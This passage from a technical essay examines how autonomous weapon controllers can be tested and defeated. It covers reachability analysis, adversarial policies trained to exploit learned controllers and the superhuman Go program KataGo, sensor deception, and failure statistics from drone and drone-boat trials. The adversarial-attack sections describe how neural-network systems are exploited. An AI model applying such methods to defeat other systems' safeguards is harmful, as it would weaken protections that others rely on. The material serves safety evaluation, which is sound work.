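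Let $F$ be the set of conditions in which the controller fails. If a condition $d$ arises at random, safety depends on the probability $\Pr(d \in F)$, which engineers can try to make acceptably small. An opponent who can create any condition in some set $D$ needs only one that is also in $F$. Safety then requires

$$D \cap F = \varnothing$$

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. A fault that occurs on one flight in a million can occur on every flight once the enemy knows how to trigger it. Real opponents have limited time and information, so it also matters how much effort they need to find such a fault.

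### The safe set as a game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating the safe set against the worst possible opponent. It grew out of the theory of pursuit games that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) applies the method to machines with learned controllers.

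Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, which is negative if the machine is breaking a rule. If the rule is to avoid a collision, $\ell$ can be the gap between two aircraft. The controller chooses commands $u$ to keep the margin high, and the opponent chooses actions $d$ from a set $D$ to make it low. The score for a flight is the lowest margin it ever reaches. If both sides play perfectly from state $x$, that score is

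$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

where "inf" and "sup" mean the lowest and highest achievable values. The symbol $\beta$ is the opponent's strategy, which may respond to the controller's present command but not to its future ones. The safe set is every state with $V(x) \ge 0$.

A computer finds $V$ by starting at the end of a flight of length $T$, where $V(x,T) = \ell(x)$, and working backwards with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

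$$\min\left\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D}\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,d)\right\} = 0$$

Here $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes under both sides' actions. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the present margin, since the worst moment of a flight can't be better than the current one. The second term covers flights whose worst moment is still to come. The controller picks the command that raises $V$ fastest, or lowers it most slowly, assuming the opponent responds in the most harmful way. If both sides play perfectly, $V$ then stays constant.

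A Simplex switch can then use $V$ as its margin and hand over to the safest command when $V$ reaches zero.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation scales poorly. Describing two aircraft in three dimensions takes at least six numbers, three for their relative position and three for their relative velocity, and a grid with 100 values for each number has 10¹² points. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor. Faster hardware makes small problems practical, but each additional number still multiplies the size of the grid.

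### What the interceptor must assume

Suppose the port interceptor is flying at 40 m/s straight towards another aircraft and must not collide with it. It can brake at 10 m/s² and then fly backwards at up to 40 m/s. Ignoring delay and position error, the interceptor needs 80 m to stop if the other aircraft is stationary.

If the other aircraft approaches at 30 m/s, stopping isn't enough. The interceptor must brake and then retreat until it is also moving at 30 m/s in the same direction. Its velocity has to change by 70 m/s, which takes 7 seconds. In that time the interceptor moves 35 m forward overall and the other aircraft covers 210 m, so the two must start at least 245 m apart. For an approach speed $c$ of up to 40 m/s, the distance needed is

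$$\frac{(v+c)^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the interceptor's speed and $a$ its braking rate.

| Other aircraft's speed | Distance needed | Time until the gap stops shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 80 m | 4 s |
| 30 m/s | 245 m | 7 s |
| 40 m/s | 320 m | 8 s |
| 50 m/s | no finite distance | never |

If the other aircraft flies at 50 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second even when the interceptor retreats at full speed. The designers can only restore a guarantee by making another assumption. If the other aircraft can keep up the chase for no more than 60 seconds, a gap of 920 m is enough. If it turns slowly, the interceptor may be able to dodge. Isaacs studied a similar case in his "homicidal chauffeur" game, where a pedestrian can sometimes escape a faster car that has a wide turning circle. These guarantees depend on the other aircraft's endurance and turning circle as well as its speed.

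The interceptor's safety depends on the maximum speed the other aircraft could reach, which may be well above its present speed. An enemy has a strong reason to hide that maximum, for instance by flying slowly within the port's radar coverage. Suppose the designers assume a maximum of 30 m/s, but the true maximum is 40 m/s. The interceptor begins to retreat at a distance of 245 m, as designed, and the two aircraft collide about four seconds later at a closing speed of 39 m/s.

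Many civil helicopters can also fly faster than 40 m/s, so the interceptor might not escape a pilot determined to ram it. The designers can reasonably assume that a civil pilot won't try, but against an enemy they can rely only on physical limits.

One response is to learn the limits from data. Fisac and colleagues had a small quadcopter measure the difference between its actual and predicted motion, and used the measurements to update the set $D$. They then turned on a fan that the quadcopter had never encountered. The quadcopter backed away from the disturbed air when it checked whether its model still matched the measurements, but it could hit the ground without that check. Their method treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so it expects the force at a given height to be about the same a moment later. That assumption is reasonable for a fan but not for an enemy, who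 can behave mildly during every observation and differently in an attack.

### Opponents trained to beat one controller

A learned controller may have weaknesses that its designers don't know about, even if they know an opponent's physical limits. An adversarial policy is a controller trained to make a particular learned controller, the victim, perform badly. The best-known experiments on adversarial policies are several years old and involve games rather than weapons.

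In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) started with simulated robots that had learned competitive games through self-play over at least 680 million time steps. They froze the coefficients of one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps. The opponent's training used the victim's actions but had no access to its coefficients.

In one game, a humanoid runner had to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, but a new one won 86 per cent of the time while lying contorted on the ground. The runner fell over without being touched. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it won 99 per cent of the time, so the sight of the blocker must have caused the falls.

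Strange behaviour alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time. A developer who tested the runner only against such aimless opponents would have concluded that it was robust.

The attack didn't work everywhere. In simulated sumo wrestling, the new opponents did worse than ordinary ones against two of three humanoid victims. They also did much worse against four-legged robots, which have fewer joints and so fewer numbers for an opponent to manipulate. But having few inputs may not protect the interceptor, whose controller could steer by a handful of positions and speeds. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned controllers remained susceptible even with few inputs and complete information about their surroundings.

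Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against the new blocker, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The second blocker had to trip the runner physically, which suggests that retraining had removed one kind of weakness but not the others.

### The attacks on KataGo

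These robots were not especially skilful. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a better player would be harder to exploit. Its target was KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations and plays the board game Go far better than any human. The team trained an adversary using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

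The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by exploiting the program's poor evaluation of large groups of stones that form a ring.

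In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A display of the software's confidence, like the one that helped pilots in icy conditions, would have given a supervisor no useful warning. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. An enemy could use a computer to find a weakness and then teach people to exploit it.

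KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence and two others. The second defence trained an adversary and KataGo against each other in turn for nine rounds. The third used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the number of positions the defender searched per move in brackets.

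| Defence | Attacks already known | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, as of May 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | a few per cent | 81% (512); 42% (65,536) |
| Different type of network (Tseng and colleagues) | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

More training on such positions did not remove the weakness. A new adversary beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

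Some evidence is also encouraging. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. One of the new adversaries won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues had also blocked an earlier attack with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and KataGo then won all 1,000 games. They later found the ring attack by training a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place.

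*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes better account of the whole board and cuts the known attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. The figures come from 24 existing games, so they don't show how the network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance doesn't imply robustness, but weaker evidence of how often an enemy could defeat a weapon. The attackers could run KataGo's network as many times as they liked, whereas an army would first have to capture a working copy of the weapon's software. Drones sometimes come down in enemy territory, but a developer can encrypt the software or have it erase itself. Without a copy, an enemy would have to develop its attack on a different system, and the attack may work poorly against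 the weapon. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong programs.

Go is otherwise an easier setting for the defender, because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and each move is one of a limited set. An enemy facing the port interceptor can also use terrain, weather and false signals.

### Pursuit experiments with drones

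Since 2025, researchers have studied learned opponents in tasks closer to the interceptor's job. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated pursuer and evader trained against each other. Hand-written pursuers did worse against the learned evader than against simpler targets and crashed often. The learned pursuer caught this evader more often and crashed much less.

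In a larger arena, however, it caught far fewer of the less agile targets than the hand-written pursuers did, and it did particularly badly against a target that hovered. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the pursuer had learned to beat its training partner rather than to intercept in general. This matters more for the port than the crashes do, because an interceptor trained only against the most difficult drone imaginable might be unable to stop an easy one.

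Few learned pursuers have faced an opponent that also learns. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many recent projects train pursuers against evaders that follow fixed rules. Its own pursuers train against an evader that learns. The paper does not address how to estimate a fast target's position, although an enemy would probably concentrate on disrupting that estimate.

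*AgilePE* (2026) transferred controllers trained by self-play from simulation to real quadcopters. In preliminary flights, a learned evader escaped a pursuer's view by exploiting the pursuer's delay in turning. These flights suggest that learned evasion can still work on real aircraft, but they involved small drones in a controlled setting.

Other researchers use a trained adversary to make a controller more robust. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes alternating between the two, so that the aircraft's controller trains against a fixed adversary and then the adversary trains against a fixed controller. The hope is that the controller will also cope with disturbances it never met in training. There are two known difficulties:

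- The adversary may stop improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, notes that the controller then overfits to a weak opponent.
- The adversary may make training less reliable. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), the results of training a collision-avoidance system became more uncertain as the adversary's share of control rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

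Formal methods can quantify a program's safety, but only against a specified opponent. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained a program to cross a grid of 36 squares while an adversary learned to collide with it. They then calculated the program's probability of reaching its goal, which would change with a different adversary.

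Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore some situations. Helsing's Centaur was also trained through self-play, which is a reason to train an adversary against it but not evidence that the adversary would succeed. There is apparently no public account of anyone trying this on Centaur or on the controllers that flew the X-62A.

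### Jamming and deception

Jamming deprives a weapon of information, and deception gives it false information. Both can cause unintended engagements, although military planners usually treat them as threats to effectiveness.

The port interceptor needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. If the rule is to land, an interceptor that no longer responds to the abort command can't hurt anyone. If contact fails at random on 1 per cent of flights, the port loses only 1 per cent of its protection. But an enemy who learns of the rule will jam the link during every attack, leaving the port unprotected each time. If the interceptor continues instead, the enemy gains less from jamming, but an operator who sees it chasing a helicopter can't stop it.

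A compromise would let the interceptor finish a pursuit it had already begun, within its 60-second limit, but not start another. This limits the harm from a wrong target to one engagement per interceptor. It also lets the enemy choose when the rule applies, so the designers must judge the rule by its worst-case result rather than by how often radios fail.

Deception is harder to allow for, because designers can set a limit on position errors but not on classification errors. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. The object was real and the camera was working, so a check for faulty sensors would have found nothing wrong.

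The turtle experiment is old and used an old classifier, and the turtle's makers had full access to the network. Weapons can also combine a camera with radar and other sensors, which makes them harder to deceive. But the most worrying deceptions for safety make a protected object look like a target, or hide the difference between them. An enemy might do this deliberately, to provoke an attack that discredits the defender, or accidentally, by disguising its own aircraft as civilian ones.

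### When two sides' systems meet

An opponent can be a person or a program that searches for weaknesses. Two automated systems can also interact to produce a harmful result that neither side wanted.

The biologist Michael Eisen documented a harmless example in 2011. Two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. After each round, both prices had therefore risen by a factor of

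$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in about 52 rounds, and one copy did reach a price above that. Each seller's rule made sense on its own, but the combination, which neither seller had tested, caused the runaway price.

The same arithmetic could apply to patrol drones on two sides of a border. Suppose one side's drones respond to any aggressive manoeuvre with one 0.9 times as strong, and the other side's drones respond with one 1.2 times as strong. The first side tests its drones against each other and finds that every exchange dies away, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. When they meet the other side's drones, the factor is 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, and the exchange grows. The first side couldn't have found this out without the other side's software, which is secret. Learned controllers make the problem worse because nobody can read their response off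 a list of rules.

The speed of an encounter limits how much a human supervisor can intervene. Two drones that start 400 m apart and fly straight at each other, each at 40 m/s, meet in five seconds. If each issues ten commands a second, each can respond to the other's moves about 50 times before they meet. A supervisor who needs three seconds to react leaves the drones only two seconds to change course.

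The best real evidence of fast, damaging interactions between automated systems comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered, and investigators found that automated trading had contributed. Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, and they have since widened their use of automatic trading pauses. A military could similarly require human approval after a fixed number of engagements, but an enemy who knew the number could provoke that many engagements to stop the defence.

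Whether a clash between machines would grow into a larger conflict is mostly conjecture. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame. People played that game, and its autonomous systems followed the game's rules, so the result is evidence about how experts expect a crisis to unfold. Apparently, there is no public record of a fight between opposing learned weapons that escalated by accident.

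However, a government may find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than of a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That tolerance wouldn't help if the machines' first mistake killed people, and governments might also take more risks with aircraft they don't mind losing.

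It is therefore reasonable to treat untested interactions as a present engineering problem and accidental war as a risk of unknown probability. A commander can reduce both by keeping the two sides' systems apart, but only while the other side cooperates.

### Soldiers and older weapons are deceived too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that deception has always been part of war. In 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais. Conventional weapons can be deceived too. In May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at British warships near the Falkland Islands. By most accounts, clouds of metal strips diverted the missiles from a frigate. The missiles then hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor, killing twelve people.

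The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard. A learned interceptor that an enemy can sometimes deceive might still cause fewer unintended engagements than a tired gun crew. But the average error rate is only part of the comparison, because copies of a network share weaknesses. Suppose a trick has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving a given operator and a 10 per cent chance of working on a given network. The chance that it works on all ten is one in ten billion for ten operators who judge independently, but close to one in ten for ten interceptors with identical software and much the same view.

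Operators aren't fully independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the same system. Once developers find a weakness, they can update every interceptor at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of soldiers.

Go allows a rare direct comparison between humans and learned programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that none of their defended programs was as robust as a human, since people easily see through the ring attack. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and not against them. No person could play the millions of practice games needed to make the comparison fair. In war, however, being impossible to practise against on that scale is an advantage for people, because an enemy can't copy a soldier and experiment on the copy.

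A fair test would put a trained crew, a conventional automatic weapon and the learned interceptor through the same simulated attacks on the port, with civil traffic present. A separate team would act as the enemy, with the same budget and time to study and adapt to each defender. The testers would count unintended engagements and missed attack drones, record how both changed as the enemy team learned, and check whether errors affected one defender at a time or all at once. The interceptor's developers would have to let the enemy team experiment on a copy of the software, as a real enemy might if it captured one.

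## What test results can show

A test shows how the port interceptor behaved on certain flights, but evaluators need to know how it will behave on others. A test campaign usually progresses from cheap, artificial trials to expensive, realistic ones.

### From simulation to the opposing team

In simulation, a computer models the aircraft, the weather, the radar and the enemy. A few hundred processors running at real-time speed can simulate 100,000 one-minute pursuits in under six hours. Testers can put a helicopter anywhere, crash as often as they like and replay a failure exactly to find its cause. But all these flights rely on the same model, so if it leaves out radar reflections from a new crane, none of them can show how the software responds to those reflections.

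In 2018, OpenAI tested a learned controller for a robot hand both in simulation and on the real hand. The hand had to turn a block to a series of requested positions, and each trial ended when it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 turns. The median number of completed turns was 50 in simulation but 13 in ten trials on the real hand, even though the developers had randomly varied friction, weight and other properties during training to prepare the controller for the real world. Without that variation, the median on the real hand was zero. The experiment is old, and the gap for an aircraft may be larger or smaller, but the simulation result did not indicate how far the score would drop on the real hand.

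In the next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, testers connect the interceptor's real onboard computer to the simulator, which feeds it artificial sensor readings in real time. This exposes faults in timing and wiring. If the computer takes 0.3 seconds to react instead of the 0.2 that the designers assumed, the interceptor flies 4 m farther at full speed before it brakes. The air and radar echoes are still simulated, so any errors in how they are modeled remain.

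Range trials use the real interceptor against real targets. Defense Daily's *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma* reports that the US Army has set aside counter-drone test lanes at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with instruments that help a company see why its system failed. But testers normally clear a range of people and other aircraft, so these trials show little about how an interceptor responds to ferries, gulls or stray helicopters.

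Announcements of range trials can also omit the most important numbers. In November 2026, Germany's procurement office announced that two attack drones, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, had passed live-fire trials. The office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many succeeded (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The trials covered only the final approach and the effect of the warhead. They did not test autonomous target selection, because a human operator authorises each strike with these drones.

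In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the system while an opposing team tries to defeat it. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes a June 2025 trial in Alaska, where the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wanted to see whether attack drones could find, hold and hit targets while their navigation and communication signals were under attack. Operational tests also expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. The Wall Street Journal, in a report summarised by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, described a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, in temperatures approaching 43°C. Servers overheated, batteries ran down and drones lost contact behind ridges. To avoid losing drones, soldiers flew them for at most half their maximum flight time.

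An opposing team has limited time, must obey safety rules and mostly imitates methods it already knows. If it has a copy of the software, it could also train an adversary against it, as researchers did with the Go-playing program KataGo. Test results also depend on the setting. The US military's Northern Command has run several counter-drone demonstrations, but Vincent (2026), in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, reported that none had yet taken place in a city, where buildings and bystanders make shooting down drones more complicated. The Pentagon has also cut back the office that oversees its operational tests.

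Developers have to repeat some of this testing after each software change. Evidence about motors and batteries mostly carries over, but evidence about the old controller doesn't apply to a retrained one. Developers can quickly run old radar recordings through a new classifier and compare the labels. Old recordings are less useful for testing a new controller, because it would have steered differently and received different readings. It needs new simulations and at least some new flights.

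### How many clean flights are enough

At the Falcon Peak trials in Arizona in 2026, an interceptor called Bumblebee grazed its target. After a software adjustment, it destroyed the target on its next attempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Earlier that year, a Swedish drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it without human help, as described in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The adjusted interceptor and the Swedish drone each had one success in one trial, and even a system that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of that result.

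The same reasoning gives a limit for a longer run. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the interceptor makes 300 flights without entering the helicopter corridor, the bound is 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such flights, or more than four years at 20 flights a day. Lowering it to one in a million, the "improbable" level of the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, would take three million flights.

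One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, the value at which

$$(1-p)^{300} + 300\,p\,(1-p)^{299} = 0.05$$

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. More failures raise the bound further:

| Failures | Bound after 300 flights | Flights needed for 1% | Flights needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 | 47,000 |
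| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 | 78,000 |

After one failure in 300 flights, about 170 more flights without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 1 per cent, provided nobody changes the software. Developers will normally want to fix the fault instead, but they can then count the 299 earlier successful flights only if they can show that the fix changed nothing else.

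A test flight counts towards the bound on an error rate only if the error could have occurred on that flight. Suppose a helicopter came near the interceptor on 30 of its 300 flights, and the classifier labelled it correctly every time. The upper bound on the rate of mistaking a helicopter for an attack drone is then about 3/30, or 10 per cent, because the classifier could not have made that mistake on the other 270 flights.

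Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An interceptor that fails on 1 per cent of flights has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. If developers test 20 successive versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. An examiner who sees only the successful campaign would accept 1 per cent as an upper bound on the failure rate, unaware of the other attempts. The examiner therefore needs the record of every attempt.

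### When the bound no longer holds

Independent trials are hard to arrange outdoors. Suppose testers make the 300 flights on ten days, 30 a day, and the interceptor fails only in certain light. If the light on a given day decides the result of all 30 flights, the testers have really run ten trials, and up to 26 per cent of days could be bad ones. A common approximation covers the cases in between:

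$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of flights per day and $\rho$ is the correlation between flights on the same day. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 flights to the equivalent of 77 independent flights and raises the bound to about 4 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If all 300 flights took place in clear air but a tenth of real flights will be in fog, the tests put no limit on failures in fog. The overall failure rate could be as high as

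$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

Testers can reduce this problem by listing the conditions in advance and flying a set number of trials in each. To put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate in one condition, they need 300 flights without a failure, so they need 3,000 to cover ten combinations of weather and light.

An enemy will repeat any trick that works, so there may be no fixed failure rate $p$ to estimate. It would be more useful to record an opposing team's budget, how long it searched, what access it had to the software and what it found. For example, the record could state that a skilled team with a copy of the controller searched for six months and found no way to push it into the corridor. That doesn't give a failure rate, but it describes the kind of effort the interceptor has withstood.

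### Finding rare failures with less flying

Testers can avoid some of these enormous numbers in simulation by making failures happen more often and then correcting for it. In importance sampling, they draw conditions from a deliberately harsh distribution $g$ instead of the realistic one $f$, and weight each failure by how much more often $g$ produced its conditions than real life would:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

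$F(x_i)$ is 1 if the simulated flight under conditions $x_i$ fails, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the interceptor enters the corridor only if its position error towards the corridor exceeds four standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens on about one flight in 32,000. Estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent takes some 3.2 million flights in ordinary simulation. If testers shift the curve four standard deviations towards the corridor, half the simulated flights enter it, and about 450 flights are enough for the same precision.

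This reduction in test flights depends on knowing $f$ far from its centre, where there are few measurements. If the real errors spread 25 per cent more widely than the testers assumed, the true failure rate is about 22 times higher than the estimate. The shifted curve also makes errors in the opposite direction rare. If those errors cause a different accident, hardly any of the 450 flights will include it, and the estimate will look precise but be wrong.

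Testers can use adaptive search to look for failures directly. A program runs a simulated flight, measures how close it came to failing, and adjusts the wind, sensor errors or other aircraft to bring the next flight closer to failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used such a search in 2015 to find simulated near-collisions in a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Developers can study and fix the failures the search finds. If it finds none, they still don't have a failure rate, because the search may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

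In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas to test self-driving cars. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and corrected for how rarely those situations arise, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car around a test track in virtual traffic. Their correction relies on data about how people normally drive, and no comparable data exist for how an enemy will attack the port.

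Real flights can also be used to correct a simulator's estimate. Suppose the interceptor misses 20 per cent of attack drones in 100,000 simulated flights. Testers then make 200 real flights and repeat each one in the simulator under the same conditions. On six flights the real interceptor misses and the simulated one doesn't, and on two flights the reverse happens. The real interceptor therefore misses four more times in 200 flights, or two percentage points more often, so the corrected estimate is 22 per cent. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 for an estimate from the real flights alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take several hundred more real flights.

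The method helps much less with rare accidents. Even if the simulator and the real aircraft agreed on all 200 flights, by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to 1.5 per cent of flights. Using that simulator to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean assuming that it is far more accurate than the flights have shown. This is one reason to seek a formal proof for the parts of the specification that allow one.

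### The Navy's drone boats

The public record of trials is patchy, but three failures off California in 2025 are fairly well documented. They involved unarmed boats in Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, but the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Ukrainian site dev.ua, relaying TechCrunch, reports that more than a dozen malfunctioned. Four sailors warned that people could die if nobody corrected the software configuration, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that several boats had needed towing because of a software fault, which it fixed before tests resumed, as Chomsky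 reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

The drifting boats became a hazard to others, even though stopping is a natural fallback for a boat. The case also shows why identical machines don't provide independent trials. If one fault stopped a dozen boats, the testers observed a single failure repeated across them. Had all the boats worked, a dozen clean runs on the same night would have provided little more evidence than one.

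In June, a boat running L3Harris software was under tow with its autonomy switched off when the autonomy came on unexpectedly. The boat sped away while still tied to the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The runaway boat then turned back towards him before other crews rescued him. Investigators traced the accident to an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent a command that disabled a safety lock, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. L3Harris said the operator didn't work for it. The Navy's boats later got a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their current mode.

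The software had a rule to stay 80 m from every other object. This rule makes sense at sea, but a boat on a short tow rope can't obey it. The rule could therefore have worked as written and still helped cause the accident. It remains unexplained why the boat then advanced on the towboat.

In July, a US Navy drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed this accident and one in June on software failures and human error. These included failed communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth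 nearly $20 million, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

### Small aircraft and interceptors

Other recent trials involved smaller aircraft, several of them also made by Anduril:

| Trial | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X, Germany, January 2025 | One spun and crashed near soldiers | Rotor fault |
| Fury, summer 2025 | Engine damage during a ground test | Mechanical fault |
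| Anvil, Oregon, August 2025 | A test started a 22-acre fire | Not given |
| Altius, Florida, November 2025 | Two crashed in separate tests, one from 8,000 feet | Not given |
| Several interceptors, Arizona, 2026 | Two only grazed their targets, one hit its target without destroying it, and one could not take off | Heat for the failed take-off |

Anduril called the crashes "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, according to the Reuters report reproduced in LexisNexis' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Two failures in 200 tests would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per cent, but nobody outside the company knows whether there were only two. Anduril also said it had fixed the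 Ghost X's rotor problem.

About 20 companies took part in the Arizona trials. One of them, Harmattan AI, hit a target without destroying it, then shot one down with a second interceptor in under two minutes. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Bumblebee, declined to comment on its near miss. The Bumblebee makes direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time, according to the maker's data reported in Ekonomim's *Pentagon sınır güvenliğinde doktrin mi değiştiriyor?*, but the data include neither the number of attempts nor a definition of an attempt.

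In July 2026 the US Army tested new software that would let the Bumblebee drone find and ram small drones by itself. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* reported that officials and operators thought the software needed more work before production. This is one of the few public judgements about a weapon's targeting software rather than its airframe or radio.

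The publicly known causes of the accidents above are mostly hardware faults, communication failures, errors in ordinary code and human mistakes. None of the accidents is clearly due to a learned controller. This is weak evidence that learned controllers are reliable, partly because a drone that overheats on the ground fails before its controller could select a wrong target. A network's misreading of a scene is also harder to detect than a broken rotor because it leaves no broken part in the wreckage. To determine whether the hardware or the network failed, investigators need the sensor readings and network outputs from the moments before the failure, which manufacturers seldom publish.

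### Hit rates for the HX-2

The most detailed public figures from the war in Ukraine are for Helsing's HX-2, which can fly up to 100 km and uses onboard software to find a target again after losing its radio link. The reported results differ widely. The last column gives the two-sided 95 per cent range for the true rate, where the source gives a count.

| Setting | Who supplied the figure | Result | 95% range |
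|---|---|---|---|
| Front line in Ukraine | Ukrainian document given to Germany | 5 hits in 14 cases | 13–65% |
| Trials with a Ukrainian regiment, 2025 | German defence ministry presentation | 25% took off | No count |
| Front line in Ukraine | Soldiers of the 59th Brigade | About 80% of launched drones hit | No count |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Helsing | Close to 100% hits | No count |
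| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | Published exercise results | 15 hits in 17 engagements | 64–99% |

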